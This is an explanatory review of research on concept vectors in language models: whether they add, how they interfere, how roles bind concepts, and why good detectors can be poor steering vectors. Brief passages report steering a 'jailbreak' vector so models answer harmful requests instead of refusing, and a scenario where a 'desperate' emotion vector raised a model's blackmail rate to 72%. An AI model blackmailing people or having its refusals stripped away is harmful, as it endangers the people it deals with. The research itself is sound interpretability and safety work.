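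Related concepts cause a similar problem. The vectors for dog and cat both contain the animal vector, so their sum contains it twice, while the vector for a text about a dog and a cat may contain it only once. If the animal part and the two specific parts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the sum and the text's vector is 0.94. Double counting therefore barely lowers the cosine, although steering with both vectors would push twice as hard towards "animal" as towards the part specific to "dog" or "cat".

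*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compared the vectors for phrases such as "red ball" with the sums of their words' vectors. It used embedding models, which are trained to give a whole text one vector. In the models from Google and Mistral, "red-colored ball" was closest to "red ball", followed by the sum of "red" and "ball", which was closer than sentences such as "color of ball is red" or either word alone. But embedding models are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so this is weaker evidence about the residual stream of a model that predicts the next token.

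A related test adds the vectors for two pieces of a word and compares the sum with the vector for the whole word. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Aya and Gemma 2, the sum matches the whole-word vector after a linear map, even when the model processes each piece separately. In Llama models, they match only when the model processes the pieces together. A match in that case is weaker evidence for addition, because the second piece's activation may already represent the whole word.

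A stricter test is to predict combinations that were not used to estimate the vectors. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) formalise this test in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They estimate how much each attribute contributes to an embedding, use those estimates to rebuild the embeddings of unseen combinations, and check whether each rebuilt embedding retrieves the right item. In Llama 3.2 1B, the vectors for the mean and standard deviation of a list of numbers failed a test of this kind.

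### Good detectors that do not add up

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call two concept vectors compositional if some positively weighted sum of them gives the vector for the combination. They averaged the embeddings of images of single objects to get vectors for three colours and three shapes, then trained a linear model to recognise combinations, such as red spheres, from the scores for the two parts. Mean average precision, for which 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for these combinations, 0.81 for the colours and sizes of birds, and 0.63 for the topic and truth of statements. With random vectors, it was 0.45 for the birds and 0.46 for the statements.

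Colour vectors were roughly perpendicular to shape vectors, but not to each other. Centring the data is enough to explain why the colour vectors were not perpendicular, as with siblings in a hierarchy, because three evenly spread colours then have cosines of −0.5 with each other. Also, no object is both red and blue all over, so the sum of the red and blue vectors doesn't correspond to any object.

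Vectors that detect their concepts well may still fail to add. One method for finding concepts without labels reached an AUROC of 0.91 at detecting single concepts in the images of objects, but only 0.78 on combinations. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Object | Activation | Score on (1, 0.9) for "red" | Score on (−0.9, 1) for "sphere" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | (1, 1) | 1.9 | 0.1 |
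| Red cube | (1, −1) | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Blue sphere | (−1, 1) | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Blue cube | (−1, −1) | −1.9 | −0.1 |

Both vectors sort the objects perfectly by the sign of the score, and they are perpendicular to each other. But their sum, (0.1, 1.9), has almost no red component, so its cosine is 0.74 with a red sphere and 0.67 with a blue one. Differences in means over the same four objects would point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose sum points exactly at the red sphere.

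### Analogies inside a subspace

Addition may work for part of an activation and fail for the rest. An activation carries information about a word's spelling, sound and grammar as well as its meaning, and there is no reason to expect the spellings of "Athens", "Greece" and "China" to combine to give that of "Beijing".

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, separated these kinds of information in Llama-2-7B using attention heads, the units that copy information from one token to another. Earlier work had found some heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. What a head copies from an activation h is OVh, where O and V are two of its learned matrices. The researchers added up the products OV of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads to get a single matrix L, the "concept lens", and computed

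$$L\,h(\text{Athens}) - L\,h(\text{Greece}) + L\,h(\text{China})$$

Feucht and colleagues counted the answer as correct if, among all the words in the task, Beijing's transformed activation was closest to the result. Accuracy was 80% with the lens and 47% with raw activations. With the lens, analogies about capitals worked as well as asking the model directly after showing it five examples. They also report that a "token lens" built from the other heads raised accuracy on word forms, such as "code" to "coding", from about 30% with raw activations to about 80%.

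A simple calculation shows why raw activations do worse. Suppose each activation is the sum of a meaning vector of length 1 and a spelling vector of length s, and the spelling vectors are perpendicular to the meaning vectors and to each other. If the meanings add perfectly, the result is Beijing's meaning vector plus or minus the spelling vectors of the three words in the question. Its dot product with Beijing's activation is 1. If the meanings of "China" and "Beijing" have a cosine of 0.5, its dot product with China's activation is 0.5 + s², because the result still contains China's spelling vector. China's dot product is therefore larger when s exceeds 0.71. This fits the errors that Feucht and colleagues saw on some word-form tasks, where the wrong answer was often one of the words in the question.

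If the analogies held for whole activations, multiplying by L would not have been necessary, since a matrix preserves every exact sum. The result therefore supports additivity for meanings but not for whole activations. The researchers chose the heads for how they copy text, so they did not select the subspace to make analogies work. They could also reduce L to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions without losing accuracy.

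Some relations can't be represented by adding a fixed vector in any subspace. A vector that led from "likely" to "unlikely" and from "unlikely" back to "likely" would have to equal its own negative, so it would have to be zero. A vector that led from each word to its first letter would have to take both "remember" and "river" to "r", so the two words would need the same vector.

### The ingredients of a definition

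Mathematical definitions state exactly what a concept consists of. A monoid, for example, is a semigroup with an identity element. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff compared the vector for each of 14 mathematical structures with the closest weighted sum of the vectors for the concepts in its definition. This is an easier test than plain addition because the weights could be chosen to fit.

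The best sums of ingredient vectors explained about 0.2 of the squared length of a structure's vector, while the same number of randomly chosen mathematical concepts explained 0.12 to 0.17. Three random directions in thousands of dimensions would explain about 0.001, so most of the fit comes from a general resemblance between mathematical concepts. A structure's own ingredients fitted better than another structure's in only about 60% of cases.

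Gangloff also checked whether adding the same requirement always moves the vector in the same direction. For example, requiring inverses turns a monoid into a group and a semiring into a ring. If this requirement added a fixed vector, like the step from "king" to "queen", the difference between the monoid and group vectors would be parallel to the difference between the semiring and ring vectors. Across 21 pairs, differences for the same requirement had an average cosine of 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for different requirements. Vectors built from word counts had a higher average for the same requirement, at 0.17.

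Noise lowers these cosines but can't fully explain how low they are. Two vectors for the same concept, built from separate halves of its texts, had a cosine of about 0.70. If 30% of each vector's squared length is noise, and a structure's vector overlaps with its parent's as much as Gangloff measured, then noise makes up about two thirds of the squared length of the step between them. Perfectly parallel steps would still have a measured cosine of about 0.3.

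The failure may have more to do with the texts than with the model. Texts about groups rarely discuss associativity, so their average activation may not represent it at all. Fourteen structures are also too few to rule out that some definitions compose well. Gangloff adds that the vectors could combine in a non-linear way, which steering and other linear methods could not use.

### How overlapping vectors interfere

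When a researcher adds two concept vectors, each also changes the score for the other unless they are perpendicular. Let a and b have length 1 and cosine c. Adding both to an activation h changes the score on a by

$$a \cdot (h + a + b) - a \cdot h = a \cdot a + a \cdot b = 1 + c$$

Adding a alone would change it by 1. The table also shows the change from adding three vectors that all have cosine c with each other, and the strength at which adding two vectors together changes each one's score by exactly 1.

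| Cosine c | Change with two vectors | Change with three vectors | Strength needed with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.43 |

Overlaps of this size occur in practice. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured cosines in Llama-3.2-3B of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair would raise the score for "concise" by 0.55 instead of 1, and adding the second pair would raise the score for "casual" by 1.46.

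Unequal lengths make interference worse. Before scaling, the longest personality vector in the same model was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7. If b is 2.8 times as long as a and their cosine is −0.3, adding both moves the score on a by only 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 times as much as adding a alone, so b would cancel most of a's effect.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes several ways to combine two vectors. One removes b's component along a, which leaves b − ca. Adding a and this remainder moves the score on a by 1 and the score on b by 1 + c − c². For c = −0.3, the score on b moves by 0.61, which is less than plain addition gives. The order matters because only the first vector is sure to keep its full effect on its own score. For a concept and its parent, such as dog and animal, this method would remove the animal component from the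 dog vector, which is useful if the sum already includes the animal vector. Other methods average the two vectors or add them at neighbouring layers.

All of this assumes that later layers read each concept along its own concept vector, but they may not. The earlier probes for "cat" and "happy", for example, read two overlapping vectors without interference. The cosine between concept vectors therefore indicates a risk of interference, not how much occurs.

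### Length and normalisation

Perpendicular vectors can also weaken each other, because each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream. Suppose an activation has length 10 and we add perpendicular vectors of length 5, each also perpendicular to the activation. The share of the normalised vector that belongs to the first concept is its length divided by the total length:

| Vectors added | Total length | Share of each added concept | Share of the original activation |
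|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Adding five concept vectors reduces each concept's effect by a quarter and shrinks the activation's original content by a third. Strengthening the vectors to compensate would shrink that content further, including the information the model needs to write a relevant answer.

### Overlap and the model's own mistakes

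Interference might also affect a model when nobody steers it. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They took the activations for the two simpler questions (who wrote *1984*, and when George Orwell was born), subtracted the average for similar prompts, and measured the cosine between the results. They kept only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately.

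Llama-3.2-3B gave fewer correct answers when the two activations overlapped more. The correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855 across groups of questions sorted by overlap. It would probably be weaker across single questions, because grouping averages out much of the variation. Predicting accuracy from overlap didn't require running the combined question. Overlap also predicted errors in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and in questions about facts in languages other than English, except for Chinese in the Qwen model.

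Lu and colleagues propose that the model recovers overlapping concepts imperfectly. Exact recovery is possible in theory, but noise makes it harder when the vectors are similar. The evidence from language models is correlational, so something else, such as how well the model has learned a topic, could affect both overlap and accuracy.

### Steering towards several concepts at once

Under favourable conditions, the effects of two vectors add almost exactly. *PERSONA* (2026) reports personality trait scores after steering with a vector for "inventive", a nearly perpendicular vector for "nervous", and both together.

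| Steering | Inventive | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 |
| Inventive vector | 88.4 | 12.8 |
| Nervous vector | 63.1 | 45.6 |
| Both, if the effects add | 88.2 | 45.4 |
| Both, measured | 87.9 | 44.8 |

Side effects should add as well. The inventive vector raised the score for "careless" by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7, so using both should raise it by 8.4. A user who wanted an inventive and nervous character would get one who is also slightly careless.

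This is one pair of traits. Ghasemi and colleagues tested all combinations of up to three from a set of five tones, and up to three from a set of five personality traits. They added the vectors at the greatest strength that kept the text coherent, and a judge model scored each target from 0 to 10. The table shows the average rise in score for the tones:

| Model | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
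|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

If the effects added, the average rise per tone would not fall like this. Some of the fall may come from the task itself, since text that is both concise and expert is harder to write than text that is only concise. The average also doesn't show whether one tone improved at another's expense. A stricter score, which is positive only when every target tone improves, was slightly negative for three tones in all three models.

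The paper's own method, ORBIT, takes the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by the chosen concept vectors and rotates it towards the combined target without changing its length. It did better than addition in most tests, including those of two and three personality traits in every model. But ORBIT acted at every layer, while the added vectors acted only at selected ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rotating.

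In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier attempts at addition had failed because they used the wrong layers and strengths. They studied three properties: the language of the answer, its brevity, and "jailbreak" (answering harmful requests instead of refusing). For each property, they computed a difference in means, scaled it to length 1, and searched for that property's best layer and strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, language worked best at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. To combine properties, they added each vector at its own layer.

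They tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 70 harmless and 70 harmful prompts. Their score was the harmonic mean of success on each property and the relevance of the answer. They compared the results with written instructions such as "Be concise":

| Combination | Average result compared with instructions | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language and jailbreak | Better in all four models | Widest in Llama-3.1-8B |
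| Language and brevity | Generally worse | Larger than for language and jailbreak |
| All three | Better in all four models | Largest |

Steering can therefore produce two or three properties at once. But instructions are a weak baseline when one of the properties is jailbreak, because the models often refused when told to comply. Instructions did better on language and brevity, where refusal isn't an issue.

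The vectors for the three properties were nearly perpendicular at most depths. The language and brevity vectors had a small positive cosine in late layers, and Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why the pair combined less reliably. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the jailbreak vector made language steering worse only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers. These results suggest that overlapping vectors combine less well, but the researchers tested only three kinds of pair. They added the language and brevity vectors at different depths in early and middle layers, so the overlap they measured in late layers wasn't between the vectors they added.

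### What a steering vector subtracts

Sparse autoencoders could in principle show what two steering vectors have in common by listing the dictionary vectors in each. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) that this can mislead, because an autoencoder can't give a dictionary vector a negative strength. A steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so it has negative strengths for the dictionary vectors that are stronger in the contrast texts.

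One example is a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. Of the dictionary vectors active on the prompts used to build it, 51.2% were more active on the contrast prompts. The steering vector should therefore subtract about half of these dictionary vectors, but the autoencoder cannot assign negative strengths, so it can only set them to zero.

A negative component can also show up as a different concept. Two of the dictionary vectors had a cosine of −0.82. In two dimensions, they could be (1, 0) and (−0.82, 0.57). A steering vector that only subtracts the first is (−1, 0). Its dot product with the first is −1, which the autoencoder turns into 0, and its dot product with the second is 0.82. The autoencoder therefore represents subtracting the first concept as adding the second. Mayne and colleagues found this pattern with a dictionary vector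 that was rarely active on either set of prompts.

The autoencoder also learned constants that offset the large component common to all activations. Subtracting one mean from another removes this component, but the autoencoder still applies the constants. As a result, four of the five strongest dictionary vectors for the corrigibility steering vector were also among the five strongest for a vector of zeros. Making the steering vector longer doesn't restore the missing component. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activations for the two sets of prompts before subtracting, which keeps the negative strengths.

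### Which colour belongs to which shape

Even a perfect sum loses information about which concepts go together. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" contain the same four concepts, so both give

$$\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle}$$

The binding problem is how to represent which properties belong to the same object. A model could avoid it by having a separate vector for each combination, such as "red square", but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 unrelated vectors, and what the model learned about red squares would not carry over to red circles.

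Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models use the tensor product representation, an older idea. It distinguishes fillers, such as colours, from roles, such as "colour of the square". It binds each filler f to its role r by taking their outer product, a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r, and then adds the tables for all the pairs.

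Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let the roles for the square and the circle be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). For the red square and blue circle, the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the colours gives a different table:

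$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To find the colour of the square, we multiply the table by a vector that has a dot product of 1 with the square's role and 0 with the circle's. Here that is (1, −0.75):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \text{red}$$

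The second table gives (0, 1), which is blue. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.

Each table, written as a list of four numbers, is still a sum of vectors, one for each pair of filler and role. The account is therefore a version of additivity in which the parts are bound pairs instead of single concepts. The cosine between two pairs is the cosine of their fillers times the cosine of their roles, so "red" for the square and "red" for the circle have a cosine of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If the roles were perpendicular, the cosine would be 0.

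Binding concepts to roles limits what a single concept vector can do. A vector for "red" averaged over texts about squares and circles contains red bound to the average of the two roles, so adding it makes both objects redder. Changing only the square from red to blue requires adding (blue − red) bound to the square's role.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to several kinds of model. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, it explained 94% of the variance in the memory vector. When they replaced that vector with the formula's prediction, the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

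Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to edit activations. After "the actor will see the student", a language model should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Researchers can change this answer by replacing activations with those from a sentence about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead constructed the replacement from the formula's predicted difference between "actor" and "linguist" in the subject role. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the constructed replacements correlated with those of real replacements at above 0.999.

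These results are clearer evidence for a sum of words bound to positions than for outer products. The sentences used 82 words and three roles, which make 159 possible pairs. In the editing experiment, the formula had 128 dimensions for words and four for roles, so the linear map could have given every pair its own unrelated vector. Predicting pairs left out of fitting is a better test of whether "actor" as subject and "actor" as object share a structure. Zhang and McCoy report that the formula passed such a test in an experiment they call exploratory.

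### "And" and "or" as operations on regions

If you add two concept vectors, a high score on one concept can make up for a low score on the other. The sum therefore doesn't work like "and" in logic, which narrows "tame" to the tame things that are also winged. Suppose something counts as having a concept if it scores at least 1 on that concept's vector. A parrot scores 1.2 on tame and 1.1 on winged, and a dog scores 4 and −1. On the sum of the two vectors, the dog scores 3 and the parrot only 2.3, although only the parrot is both tame and winged.

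In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) represents each attribute as a direction and each concept as a region. Each attribute has a threshold that divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where the thresholds for all its attributes are met. "A and B" has the attributes of both concepts, so its region is their overlap. "A or B" is the smallest concept that covers both regions, and it keeps only the attributes A and B share. A subconcept has all its parent's attributes and usually more, so its region lies inside the parent's. Containment therefore distinguishes the subconcept from its parent, which cosine similarity can't do because it is the same in both directions.

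Xiong tested the idea on five areas of WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition), using averaged last-layer activations from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled attributes such as "can fly". A direction and a threshold recovered these attributes with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions. Predicting whether one concept includes another was harder. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% for animals, while Mistral 7B scored 57% for plants.

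Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts in each area and ranked candidates for the concept just below both ("and") or just above both ("or"). The region method ranked the correct answer higher than the baseline did. The baseline looked for the concept closest to the average of the two vectors, which has the same direction as their sum. The region method also used the labelled attributes, so its advantage may not come from the logic alone.

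The results for "or" look sensible. For dog and wolf, the top answers include "predator", "animal" and "canine". For "and", the top answers are "dog", "hound" and "puppy", none of which is a wolf. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. To score "A and B", Xiong takes the lower of the two concepts' values for each attribute. If pets score 0.9 for tame and 0.1 for winged, and birds the reverse, "pet and bird" scores 0.1 on both attributes, though a pet bird should score high on both. Taking the higher values would give high scores, but Xiong uses that rule for "or". The test of "and" therefore doesn't match the definition of "and" as an overlap of regions. The evidence for attributes with thresholds is stronger than the evidence for logical operations on them.

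## Whether a direction that detects a concept also produces it

Researchers often train a detector for a concept and then add the detector's direction to the residual stream to produce that concept. A direction can detect a concept by picking up a signal that accompanies it, even if the rest of the model ignores that signal, but it can produce the concept only if adding it changes something that later layers use. Ideally, it should change nothing else.

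### How the best detector can be the worse steering vector

Suppose a story's activation is the sum of two parts. The happiness part is (1, 0) for happy stories and (−1, 0) for sad ones. The formality part is (2, 2) for formal stories and (−2, −2) for informal ones.

| Story | Activation | Score on the probe (1, −1) | Score on the difference in means, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, formal | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |
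| Happy, informal | (−1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| Sad, formal | (1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| Sad, informal | (−3, −2) | −1 | −3 |

The happy stories average (1, 0) and the sad ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means points along (1, 0). Classifying the four stories by the sign of their score along this direction gets two wrong, because formality affects the first number more than happiness does. The probe gets all four right because it subtracts the second number, which doesn't depend on happiness, to cancel the effect of formality on the first.

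The difference in means is better for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the sad formal story gives (3, 2), which is the happy formal story. Adding the probe's vector gives (2, 1), which is as happy as a happy story but half as formal as the original.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that decoders put weight on sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, this recovers the happiness vector:

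$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar split in three language models for truthfulness and sentiment. The best probe was never the best steering vector. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and this pattern held when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

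The angle between the detecting and steering directions varies by concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the two directions nearly coincide for output format but are about 83° apart (a cosine of 0.12) for hallucination, meaning inventing answers about things that don't exist instead of refusing. The angle did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered. This is unsurprising, because the angle between a probe and a difference of activations depends on the choice of coordinates.

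### Five hundred concepts on both tests

*AXBENCH*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared methods on detection and steering using the same concepts. They took lists of 500 concepts from the labels of public sparse autoencoders and tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote training examples for each concept, and each method could use up to 144 of them per concept, half with the concept and half without.

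The detection test included deliberately difficult negatives, which use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a savings bank for a concept about river banks. In the steering test, the model answered ten general instructions per concept while the researchers added the vector at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and reported results on the other five. As in the tests by Scherbakov and colleagues, the score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a judge model's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency.

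| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder vector with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder vector that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

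The linear probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score is less than half that of the difference in means. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing the dictionary vector that best detects the concept, instead of the one with the right label, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

Prompting beat every steering method on average, and so did LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights. The closest steering method was ReFT-r1, which jointly trains a single vector to detect the concept and, when added, to make the model more likely to write the example answers. This vector detected the concept about as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well as the difference in means. So one direction can do both reasonably well, but training only a detector is unlikely to find it.

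In Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues got a score of 0.32 for the difference in means at the better of two layers, which seems low compared with the average of 1.18 that Scherbakov and colleagues got in the same model. The two studies used different concepts and vectors, but the prompts may matter more. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote prompts on the theme of each concept, whereas in AxBench the model has to bring the concept into answers to unrelated instructions.

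### Newer results on AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because the dictionary vectors had poor labels. They relabelled vectors for Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". A vector got a tag as its label if it was active on posts with that tag and rarely active on others. They also required the vector to have some effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

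On several of the sites, these vectors steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still not as well as prompting. Vectors chosen for detection alone, without the requirement about the model's output, steered about as well. This seems to contradict the original result, but the two studies selected vectors differently. Wu and colleagues needed a vector for every concept on their list, even if the best one available was a poor match, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the closest matches. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's simpler topics.

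A sparse autoencoder also uses different vectors to detect a concept and to produce it. For each dictionary entry, one set of weights computes how active the entry is, and a separate vector helps rebuild the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the second vector, which avoids adding the weights a detector uses to cancel noise.

Other work also finds that prompting and trained methods perform well. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.08, almost exactly the original score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that another small trained adjustment, called a shift adapter, performed nearly as well as LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

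### Mathematical concepts that the model reads but doesn't write

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff tested steering with vectors for mathematical concepts in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, he took twelve pairs of a parent concept and a subconcept, and added the parent's vector while the model continued a text about the subconcept. In another, he added the vectors for 53 concepts while the model answered 40 simple questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week.

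Two tests measured the effect of steering. The readout passed the finished text through the unsteered model and measured how far the activations extended along the concept vector. In the other test, a judge model compared each steered text with an unsteered one and chose the one that was more about the concept.

Steering moved the parent's readout in the intended direction only within a narrow range of strengths. The added vector had to be 0.15 to 0.55 times as long as a typical activation in the larger model, and 0.36 to 0.55 times as long in the smaller one. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. At a strength of 1.3, even subtracting the parent vector raised the readout by at least 28 standard deviations.

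Within the range, the text changed much less than the readout. To check that the judge could notice small changes, Gangloff added one sentence about the parent concept, without naming it, to unsteered answers to the simple questions. This raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge preferred the edited text by 33 percentage points. Steering raised the readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge preferred the steered text by at most one percentage point. A vector can therefore move its own detector without producing the concept, so a rise in the detector's score is poor evidence that steering has worked.

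The vectors had a visible effect where the concept was already relevant. In texts about the subconcept, adding the parent vector in the smaller model raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. In answers to the simple questions, the name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words with or without steering.

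Sadeghi and Becker found a similar dependence on context for a different kind of concept. They steered models towards "unknown" on questions the models had answered wrongly. The share of questions the models declined to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when the models had been uncertain, but by only 2 to 5 points when they had been confident.

### Which vectors write their own names

Gangloff also computed a writing vector for each concept, the direction that most raises the score of the concept's name when added at a given layer. To do this, he averaged over many texts how a small change at that layer alters the final activation, then traced the name's row of the unembedding back through that average.

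If a concept vector produces its concept, it should resemble that concept's writing vector more than those of other concepts. Gangloff compared each concept vector with the writing vectors of 12 concepts from the same group, including its own. At layer 36 of the 64-layer model, the closest match was the concept's own writing vector for 78% of emotions and 28% of mathematical concepts, compared with 8% by chance. These results cover only concepts with single-token names, which leaves 43 emotions and only 15 mathematical concepts. By layer 60, the two groups were nearly equal, at 88% and 82%.

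Even emotion vectors have a low cosine with their writing vectors. It averaged 0.09 in one model and 0.06 in the other, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts. If only the component along the writing vector raises the name's score, an emotion vector needs 11 to 18 times the strength of the writing vector to have the same effect. A mathematical vector needs 50 to 100 times the strength, far beyond the point where the text becomes incoherent.

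However, when Gangloff removed the writing vector while the model was reasoning, the model wrote the word much less often but still expressed the idea. A concept vector that doesn't make the model write the concept's name might also convey the concept. The judge's comparisons are therefore better evidence than the missing names that the mathematical vectors don't convey their concepts.

Gangloff suggests that adding emotion vectors is better at producing the intended concept than adding vectors for mathematical concepts, because of how the texts used to compute them differ. Angry and happy stories differ in tone, which affects almost any next word. Texts about rings and texts about groups often continue with the same words, such as "then" and "therefore".

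### Emotion vectors that do both

Detection and steering agree for the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues studied. They measured how active each vector was when Claude read descriptions of 64 activities, and compared this with how much Claude preferred each activity. The "blissful" vector's activation correlated with preference at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. When they steered by adding 35 of the vectors, those more strongly correlated with preference generally changed it more, in the direction the correlation predicted (r = 0.85 across vectors).

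The 35 vectors are not independent tests. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between the main direction in which the emotion vectors vary and ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. A single pleasantness direction that affects preferences could produce much of the agreement. Choosing between two activities is also an easier test than writing a text that conveys a particular emotion.

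Steering with emotion vectors can change behavior as well as preferences. The "desperate" vector made the model more likely to resort to blackmail, and the "calm" vector made it less likely. Gangloff cites one scenario in which steering with an emotion vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. At that strength, his mathematical vectors did not change their own readouts. The comparison is rough because the models and the measured effects differ, and Gangloff did not run his full steering test on emotions.

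### When the examples point in different directions

A steering vector that works on average can still have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun found steering more reliable when the activation differences between paired answers point in similar directions, and suggests that a single fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly.

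Low agreement between the differences and their average doesn't rule out a single direction for those behaviours. Suppose every difference contains the same concept vector plus a perpendicular part of equal length that comes from unrelated details of the two answers. If the perpendicular parts cancel out in the average, each difference has a cosine of about 0.71 with it, even though the concept has exactly one direction. Braun's measurements are useful evidence that a vector may be unreliable, but they don't show whether the cause is that the concept's direction varies or that the pairs of answers differ in other ways.

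### Angle and length

The same added vector can also turn some activations further than others. The table shows what happens when we add a vector of length 5 to four activations:

| Length of the activation | Cosine with the vector before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.24 |

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, therefore separate steering into a change of angle and a change of length. They replace the activation h with

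$$h' = \beta\,\|h\|\left(\gamma\,\hat{v} + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\;\hat{u}\right)$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the concept direction and $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to it. The number γ sets the cosine with the concept direction, and β multiplies the length. Every token then ends up at the same angle to the concept, wherever it started.

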